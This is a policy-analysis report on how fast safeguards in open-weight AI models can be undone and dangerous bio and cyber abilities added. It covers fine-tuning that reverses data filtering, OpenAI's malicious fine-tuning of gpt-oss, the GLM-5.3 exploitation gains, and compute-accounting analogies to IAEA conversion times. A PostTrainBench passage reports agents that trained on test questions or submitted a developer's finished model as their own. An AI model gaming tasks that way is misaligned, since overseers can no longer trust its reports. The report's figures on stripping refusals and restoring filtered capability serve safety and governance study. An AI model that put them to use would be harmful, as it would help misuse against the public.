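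Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been excluded from its original training. After 0.72 H100-hours, the model handled viral species it had not been trained on as well as it handled harmless sequences, provided it had seen their close relatives. Fine-tuning helped much less with more distant groups. In one viral family, 1,000 steps closed only part of the gap with harmless sequences, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

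Wei and colleagues also tested Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses.Sing 28.9 H100-hours raised the average correlation between prediction and experiment from 0.034 to 0.164. This is still weak, though it approaches the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out viruses. Because ESM-2 differs from Evo 2 in much more than its data, the comparison is not evidence of how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter.

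In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without viral proteins, using the ESM-2 design at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed 4.8% of the entries in the protein database. The filtered models were worse on viruses but almost as good on everything else, and the gap on viruses widened with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

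So filtering works better on larger models, at least until someone fine-tunes them. Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences and recorded when each one caught up with its unfiltered twin. In the most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, this took 12–20 H100-hours, or $47–79. The cost rose steeply with size:

| Model size | Compute to restore general performance on viral proteins |
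|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | under 4 × 10^16 FLOP |
| 150 million | 2.9–4.4 × 10^17 FLOP |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10^18 FLOP |
| 3 billion | 1.4–2.4 × 10^19 FLOP |

Part of this rise occurs because larger models cost more to train on each token. But the larger models also needed more tokens, because filtering had left them further behind. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their evidence for the trend comes from one training run per model, and they note that Rathi and Radford's 2026 experiments on small language models did not show the same growth in the share of training data needed.

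The measured costs could overestimate what a determined holder would pay, because Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack. The costs also exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, though this matters little for proteins because most of the sequences are public. However, the models did depend on having data from the viral family in question, which Maiwald and colleagues take as a reason to control access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models. None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Predicting viral mutations better is still several steps from making a working pathogen, and no benchmark yet connects the two.

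### Cyberattack material and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to one of the strongest open-weight models available, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its blog describes the model, announced in October 2026, as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation that security-related text had come in with the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that the reinforcement learning itself included security tasks.

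Before release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared versions on an internal test that requires the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

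Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57 points to K3's score, and the cuts prevented about a sixth of that gain. The biology filters did much better, probably for two reasons. First, Moonshot started from K3 and did not repeat its pretraining, so whatever K3 had learned about security remained. Second, writing an attack draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Facts about viruses are easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from software engineering.

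Moonshot's modest stated aim was to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot says that closed models remain ahead. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November.

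Someone could try to train the missing 9.5 points back in. They would have less reason to do so on this test, because they could recover about half of those points by switching to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rival open model for which Moonshot reports a score of 85.7%. A safeguard in one model delays a violator only if no comparable model without it is available.

### Resistance measured as time

Researchers usually report the durability of a safeguard in steps or tokens of fine-tuning. Either figure gives a conversion time once the size of the model and the number of chips are known. Using the rule for training from the earlier arithmetic, with N parameters in use and D tokens:

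Time ≈ (6 × N × D) ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second that each achieves)

For the longest test by O'Brien and colleagues, N is 6.9 billion and D is 305 million, which gives 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about nine chip-hours at 40% of an H100's peak speed. They report that their attacks took roughly 17 hours on two H200 chips, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. Maiwald and colleagues take this to be the total for four runs, and price a single run at about $50. The formula supports their reading, since four runs of nine chip-hours would keep two chips busy for about 18 hours.

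Tokens are a better unit than steps for this purpose. Each step used about 30,000 tokens in the language-model experiment and 262,144 in the protein experiment, so ten thousand protein steps would use as much data as over eighty thousand language-model steps. The number of steps still matters because steps must run one after another, so a small job cannot make good use of thousands of chips.

The table below converts the main results into time on one machine with eight H100s, assuming the work is spread evenly across them. For unlearning, it uses 300 steps as an example of "several hundred", with each step the same size as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

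| Safeguard | Training | Chip-hours | Eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, 6.9-billion-parameter language model | 300 steps | 0.3 | 2 minutes |
| Filtering, same size of model (O'Brien and colleagues) | Longest test, 305 million tokens | 9 | about 1 hour |
| Filtering, genome model (Wei and colleagues) | Recovery on close relatives of known viruses | 0.72 | 5 minutes |
| Filtering, genome model (Wei and colleagues) | Partial recovery in predicting mutations | 28.9 | 3.6 hours |
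| Filtering, protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | Full recovery, most expensive case | 12–20 | 1.5–2.5 hours |

The 305 million tokens in the second row is the point at which O'Brien and colleagues stopped testing. Maiwald and colleagues describe it as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted that amount of training. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, full recovery would take longer than an hour, and nobody has measured how much longer.

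These models are small, and a violator would want a large one. Suppose someone had filtered GLM-5 in the same way. If 305 million tokens were enough to undo the filtering, the job would take about as long as the earlier fine-tuning example, 47 minutes on 64 H100s. If the number of tokens had to scale with the length of pretraining, it would take 16 billion tokens and 1.7 days on the same chips. The protein models needed a larger share, between 0.25% and 0.42% of their pretraining tokens. The same share for GLM-5 would take 8 to 13 days on 64 chips, or less than a day on 1,024.

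The longest of these estimates is similar to the IAEA's conversion time of 7–10 days for plutonium metal, but it is also the least certain. It applies a result from protein sequences to a language model over 200 times larger in total parameters, and it requires at least 70 billion tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of only about 150 million tokens and trained on it twice. On current evidence, the best-tested safeguard adds between an hour and a few days for a holder with a modest number of chips. O'Brien and colleagues' longest run took nine chip-hours, which is about 0.001% of a month's capacity in a data centre with 1,000 H100s.

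Anyone able to run 100 training steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost, so O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that their filter would stop a capable attacker by making training expensive. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000 to create, thousands of times the price of a fine-tuning run, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. It is unknown how much of that material a violator would need.

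If they are right, filtering mainly lengthens the preparation. Under the IAEA's convention, that delay would not count towards a timeliness goal. Collecting documents also uses almost no compute, so it would barely show in a data centre's records.

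## Experiments that add dangerous ability to existing weights

Undoing a safeguard gives a violator whatever the model could do, or could easily have learned, without the safeguard. Some violators will want a model that is better at the dangerous task. OpenAI ran probably the most thorough public test of how much more capable they could make one. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion active. Before the release, OpenAI trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that anyone else could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

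### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL software, the ability to collect training data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's best RL methods, so their software was probably better than what most real attackers would have.

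The researchers first aimed to end the model's refusals. An extra round of RL, with only mild adjustments, brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its scores on general tests. Their second aim was to raise its ability in the two fields, and they worked on each field separately.

### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it worked, and added questions and exercises from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so they built extra practice material for that skill.

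Four internal tests measured the result. One has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how scientists rarely write down. Another requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the other two, the model must work out why an experiment failed. ProtocolQA uses published protocols, while TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that aren't available online, which experts wrote down from their own laboratory work. The study shows the scores as charts, so the percentages below come from an online summary, Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

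| Model | Tacit knowledge | Threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Without refusals | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Without refusals, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, without refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
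| Best of three other open-weight models | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |

Ending the refusals made the largest difference, raising the score on threat questions from zero to 62.5%, presumably because the model already had the knowledge. Browsing produced nearly all the gain on tacit knowledge. The biology training then added 0.3 to 4.6 points per test, some of which may be noise, since Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their margins of error are several points wide. On the two protocol tests, the final model scored less than three points higher than the original. It remained well behind o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, and further behind the experts, whose reference scores were 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench.

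Wallace and colleagues put their model one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but o3 scored higher in the Paper Notes figures and in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Either way, the two models were close on that test.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than a version of DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. On the virology test, browsing and biology training seem to have lowered the model's score. According to Paper Notes, it scored 42.2% with only its refusals removed and 36.4% when both were also added.

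The three other open-weight models in the table were DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of them came close to gpt-oss without any malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI counted this in favour of releasing the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if every developer only checks that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than those already available, small increases can still add up to a dangerous level of ability.

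Wallace and colleagues also looked at the effect of the safeguards in pretraining. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology datasets. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without the halving, did no better at biology. The halving therefore seems to have offered little protection, and an attacker might gain little by putting the data back. OpenAI's intervention was much weaker than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering. Wallace and colleagues still say that further pretraining might have achieved more than their RL did, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

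### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, for example by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. The model could use standard security tools and browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which measured the share of challenges the model solved at least once in 12 attempts.

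Training raised this score slightly, by less than the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored three percentage points below o3. The other test used five simulated computer networks, in which an attacker has to combine several steps, such as finding a password and using it to reach another machine. No model broke into any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but according to the model card, every model failed even with hints.

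Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, made little difference here. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It failed mostly by misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools or giving up too early on a promising approach, which have little to do with security. The original model had already been trained extensively in these general skills, and 264 more puzzles did not improve them much. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither gained more than four points.

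Repeated attempts could make up for some of the model's missing skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that with 367 attempts per challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional set. Someone using their own machines to search published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside another organisation's network probably could not.

### The budget in chip-days

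At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 21 days on 1,000 chips. That is more than a hundred times the compute of the 10-billion-token RL job in the earlier worked example, and over three times what Nvidia used for the RL of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. This worst case therefore assumes weeks of training rather than hours, and more than modest compute. A data centre with 1,000 chips would have to use 69% of a month's capacity, which even crude compute accounting should reveal.

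These figures describe what the attacker could spend, not what OpenAI's own runs cost. The company left estimates of the real cost of such training for later. The budget may also have been more than the attack could use. Wallace and colleagues list their small, narrow training dataset as a limitation, and more chips would not have fixed that.

The original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or $4.2 million at the same price. An attacker with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could therefore pay for the computing for one successful repeat, but would lack the data, the money for failed attempts and the expertise to make such a run work.

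METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. One that it adopted was to add training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, which meant building a new dataset and training on it. This suggests that a team that already has the chips, software and expertise can complete a similar round of improvements in about three weeks.

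METR also notes that it was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. A government that broke an agreement on AI could also spend far more than a few million dollars.

### OpenAI's "High" level and later models

OpenAI rates a model's dangerous capability as "High" if it would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, the model would have to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the maliciously trained gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far below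 the thresholds the model was, or apply them to a newer model.

Other models have since surpassed the result. OpenAI used o3 as its main comparison because o3 was below High, but by the time of the study OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that does better on virology than any model it had tested before. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

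Open-weight models have also advanced. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved most of Moonshot's hacking test after the company's cuts, so someone with that model may not need OpenAI's procedure. Wallace and colleagues had already written that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

The small effect of OpenAI's training could be a more lasting finding than the model's rating, but it does not set a general limit on what post-training can add. Moonshot's additional post-training more than doubled Kimi K3's score on that test, even with the cuts. That program was far broader than OpenAI's 264 puzzles, and K3 is a much larger model. OpenAI's result therefore suggests that narrow training adds little to a model whose developer has already trained it extensively.

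### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to do something new, or only makes it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. They usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

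pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@64 of 73%. If RL raises its pass@1 to 60%, the improvement looks large, although the model could already find the solution. Researchers call this sharpening. If RL instead raises pass@k even when *k* is large, the model can solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) concluded that RL mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has. The base model could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and the range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training continued. Six popular RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which is training on the outputs of a stronger model, did extend a model's abilities.

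Several papers from 2026 suggest that modest amounts of RL mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting, although longer training also improved the reasoning a little. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence, because it would correspond to solving 19 problems instead of 20 on a 30-problem test. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, which its subtitle summarizes as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

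The best-known reply, *ProRL*, argued that RL does extend what a model can solve if developers continue it for long enough. The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found only sharpening when the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its base model's limits.

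Some of the strongest evidence for new ability comes from agents, models that use tools over many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes using RL to train the open-weight GLM 4.5 Air as an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. The Composer 2 results described earlier also suggest that training can add new ability.

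A calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so no realistic test would show that it has the ability. If RL raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but completing the task is in practice a new ability. Sharpening a model on short problems can therefore give it new abilities on long tasks, which include many of the most worrying uses of AI, such as breaking into a network.

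### The ceiling on conversion

This dispute matters for conversion time because RL has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a task fails. With a success rate of one in 10,000 and 64 attempts per task, only about 0.6% of tasks would produce any successes. Nearly all the compute would go to attempts that don't improve the model, and a violator could not fix this just by waiting a little longer.

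If RL only sharpens existing abilities, a violator can get at most what the weights already produce on a lucky attempt, which might take hours or days. To go further, the violator would have to pretrain the model on new data, distil a stronger model or wait for better weights. If long RL runs can extend a model's abilities, a violator could get more from RL, but this would take more compute and leave a larger trace in the compute accounts. Current evidence suggests that short runs on short problems mostly sharpen existing abilities, while some larger or differently designed runs extend them.

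A developer can estimate part of this ceiling before releasing a model by removing its refusals and testing it with hundreds of attempts per task, as in the 367-attempt estimate for gpt-oss. The method works best for short tasks that a computer can check, and would give little information about the 20-step task above.

The value of sharpening also depends on the consequences of failure. Someone looking for software flaws can have a computer check thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, so a more reliable model mainly saves them money. In a laboratory, each failed attempt uses up materials and time, and a novice may not be able to tell good advice from bad. Going from occasional to regular success could matter much more there, although OpenAI's biology training produced little such improvement on the protocol tests.

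### Whether AI agents can do the work

OpenAI's imagined attacker knew how to post-train a model. If AI agents could do that work, people without the expertise might manage it too, and experts could do it faster. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well agents can post-train models. Each agent had a small base model, one H100 chip, internet access and 10 hours to raise the model's score on a given test, but no starter code or training data. The benchmark used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, covering mathematics, programming, science, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools.

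In the original version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The models scored 7.5% before post-training, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about half a year before the paper, scored 9.9%. The later conference version reports a best score of 27.9%.

The results behind this average varied widely between tests. On tool use, one agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. On competition mathematics, the best average was 5%, compared with 29.2% for the official models. Each agent trained its model for a single test, whereas the official versions have to be good at many things.

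Even the gain over the untrained models overstates how much the agents taught. The base models often failed because they gave answers in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Approaching 50% would probably require RL, distillation or new methods, but the agents mostly relied on ordinary fine-tuning. Only Claude models used RL, always as a second stage.

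Ten hours on the chip cost up to $30. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised Gemma-3-4B's programming score from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes, and using the agent cost $4.62. When its first training job ran out of time, the agent cut the amount of data and tried again, and it later fixed a software error without help. This kind of troubleshooting would otherwise take an engineer's time.

But a user could not always trust the results. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for cheating, and it flagged 23 cases among the agents they added later. Some agents had trained on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one of the models and submitted the developer's finished version instead. A violator without the expertise to check such work could end up with a model that passes a test but fails at the real task.

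Newer agents are probably better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) compares agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and other recent models, along with software built to guide post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates practice tasks for training models to do post-training.

A violator would care especially about progress in open-weight agents, because the provider of a closed agent could notice the work or refuse to do it. In the original paper, the best open-weight agent, GLM-5, scored 13.9%, well behind the leading closed agents. *TrainExplorer* already uses GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.2, to run several of its post-training systems.

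These experiments suggest that agents can already take over much of the routine engineering in a small fine-tuning job. They are weaker evidence that agents can replace the scarcer expertise needed to prepare data and tests. PostTrainBench gives the agent a finished test that scores each version of the model, but a violator in biology would have to create such a test. To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had PhD scientists write 52 protocols with three questions each and recruited 12 experts to set the human reference score. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have. Until agents can supply that knowledge, they will shorten the programming and debugging more than the preparation of data and tests.

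## Released models as evidence: the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking added little, perhaps because it used only 264 practice tasks. A much broader training programme by the Chinese company Z.ai had a much larger effect in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5, with open weights on 16 June, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is far better than GLM-5.2 at building working cyberattacks. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that both models have the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training".

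The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is the clearest public case of a developer turning an existing model into one with a dangerous ability. Both models have public weights and recorded release dates, and outside groups have tested them.

### Three tests of hacking ability

Z.ai published scores for both models on three cybersecurity tests:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% |
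| ExploitGym, two hours per task | Build a working attack | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | Build a working attack | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| ExploitBench | Attack one well-protected program, with partial credit | 24.4% | 54.4% |

In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model searches a program's code for a known flaw and confirms it by making the program fail, which is much less than a usable attack requires. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that when CyberGym's developers looked for previously unknown flaws, they got 759 crashes but confirmed only nine such flaws among them.

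The other two tests measure exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym counts how many attacks the model completes within a time limit. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Software runs each submission and awards up to 16 points, depending on how much control the attack gains. Z.ai made three attempts at each task and credited the model with anything it achieved in any of them. The model's score of 54.4% is an average of 8.7 points per task.

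A time limit favours fast models, and Z.ai calculated GLM-5.3's times at 115 tokens per second, compared with 40 for Kimi K3. But speed can't explain much of the improvement over GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture. GLM-5.3 completed more than twice as many attacks in two hours as GLM-5.2 did in six.

The gains were largest in exploitation partly because GLM-5.2 had little room to improve on CyberGym. Comparing the odds of success (successes per failure) corrects for much of this. The odds rose about 1.6-fold on CyberGym and fourfold on the two-hour version of ExploitGym, so exploitation still improved more.

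The number of steps in an attack probably explains much of the rest. If each ExploitGym task had ten equally hard steps, all of which had to succeed, GLM-5.2's success rate of 3.3% would mean it got each step right 71% of the time, and GLM-5.3's 12.1% would mean 81%. That moderate improvement at each step would have nearly quadrupled the number of completed attacks. There was a similar pattern outside security on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of general work on a computer, where GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 88.2%. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, the score rose from 4.6% to 28.3%.

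GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models at exploitation. Baptista and Chen reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. Mythos 5 also completed 181 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and 247 in six.

### Planned and unplanned abilities

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, Z.ai did not intend to improve the model's ability to exploit flaws so much. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew.

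Outsiders can't check how much of GLM-5.3's training involved building attacks, because Z.ai has not published the training tasks. The model's gain could plausibly have been unplanned, since Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at exploitation even though Moonshot had removed security material from its new training. General practice at long programming tasks seems to make models better at building attacks too.

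This would complicate any rule against training models for cyberattacks. A developer could break the rule by accident while training a programming assistant, and one who broke it deliberately could claim to have been training a programming assistant. An inspector who knew only how much compute a run had used could not tell an accidental violation from a deliberate one.

The training was mostly RL. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as describing "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". An environment is a simulated workspace in which the model attempts a task. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it used AI agents to build them and, in some cases, the scoring. A separate agent checked whether each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader's grades only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished or untouched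 one.

AI agents therefore did some of the preparation that OpenAI had found difficult to do by hand. The agents would have much more trouble producing reliable practice tasks for laboratory biology, where a computer can't check the results.

Z.ai also dealt with the delay that slow attempts cause in RL by training on each attempt separately, instead of waiting for a whole batch, and by splitting the records of long attempts into shorter segments. According to a Z.ai figure relayed by SemiAnalysis, the company's engineering improvements together made RL more than 2.3 times as fast.

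Distillation from stronger American models could also explain the gains. That would matter for conversion time, because a violator without access to a stronger model could not use the same method. Interconnects describes distillation as a minor factor, since copying a model's answers does not provide the environments or the software needed for RL on this scale. Nobody outside Z.ai can rule out distillation without seeing the training data.

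### Duration and compute

Z.ai has not published how long the post-training took or how much compute it used, but the dates of the two models give a rough idea of its length. The gap between GLM-5.2's release and the announcement of GLM-5.3 was 59 days by CAISI's date for GLM-5.2, or 53 days by Interconnects' date of 22 June. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. That would leave most of the gap for work on GLM-5.3.

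The training run may have been much shorter than 59 days, since the same interval had to cover testing and any new practice tasks. It may also have started before GLM-5.2 was public, if Z.ai went back to the base model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the new model as a fine-tuned GLM-5.2, but the model card mentions only a shared base. "Weeks" is probably right, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

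The amount of compute is even less certain, but the earlier arithmetic shows what was feasible. If Z.ai used a tenth of GLM-5's pretraining compute for RL (DeepSeek's share for V3.2 was at least a tenth), that would be 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At the rates of chip use in the worked example, 1,024 H100s would need about 34 days. If the chips averaged only 5% of their peak speed, finishing in 59 days would take about 2,700 H100s.

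If those guesses are roughly right, the run would have occupied a 1,000-chip data centre for at least a month. Compute accounting should detect an attempt to hide a job that large, but it could miss the undoing of a safeguard, which may use less compute than the measurement error.

A violator interested only in cyberattacks might need less compute than Z.ai used, because Z.ai was also training the model for general programming and office work. But if the exploitation gains came from that general training, a violator who skipped it would not get them. Z.ai has not published scores from partway through the run, which would show how quickly each ability appeared.

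GLM-5.2 was like plutonium in irradiated fuel, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three months to convert for use in a weapon. Z.ai's 59 days fall in the middle of that range. The matching detection goal is three months, and an inspectorate that took that long to discover a secret run like Z.ai's would have found it about a month after the model was finished.

### The delayed release of the weights

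Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks after announcing the model. According to Axios, Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings in the meantime. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

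Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported. That was 73 days after the release of GLM-5.2. The company had described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the last is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

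The delay also did not cover every GLM-5.3 model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, but had not yet released those of the full model, which has 753 billion.

Running the full model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, which regards this as a severe obstacle. That is true for a home user, but three H100s have enough memory. The full weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, so the 217-gigabyte figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which may be less capable than the original.

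### Government tests

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It had rated GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. CAISI ran GLM-5.3 on each ExploitBench task three times, kept the best result for each, and reported an average of about 9.8 points out of 16. Z.ai had reported a somewhat lower score of 8.7, so it does not seem to have exaggerated.

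Japan's AI Safety Institute made the best comparison of the two models. It gave each model one attempt at each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, with a limit of 300 exchanges between the model and the test software. The results appear in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report:

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks reaching the top level | Tasks reaching the top three of five levels |
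|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |

At the top level, the attack takes control of what V8 does next. In seven of GLM-5.3's eight successes, the attack could run any code the attacker chose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes tests in which the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, had averaged 20 such results, while Kimi K3 had achieved none. In total, the 41 tasks cost about $679 and took GLM-5.3 around 74 hours, an average of less than two hours each.

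The institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion because GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in the first run, well below its predecessor. Staff then found from the records that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the tasks. They changed three settings that controlled whether the model was in reasoning mode and whether it could see its earlier reasoning, and the score rose almost fourteenfold with the same weights. An evaluator who misses a fault like this could declare a dangerous model safe, and a violator could gain more from fixing the surrounding software than from weeks of training.

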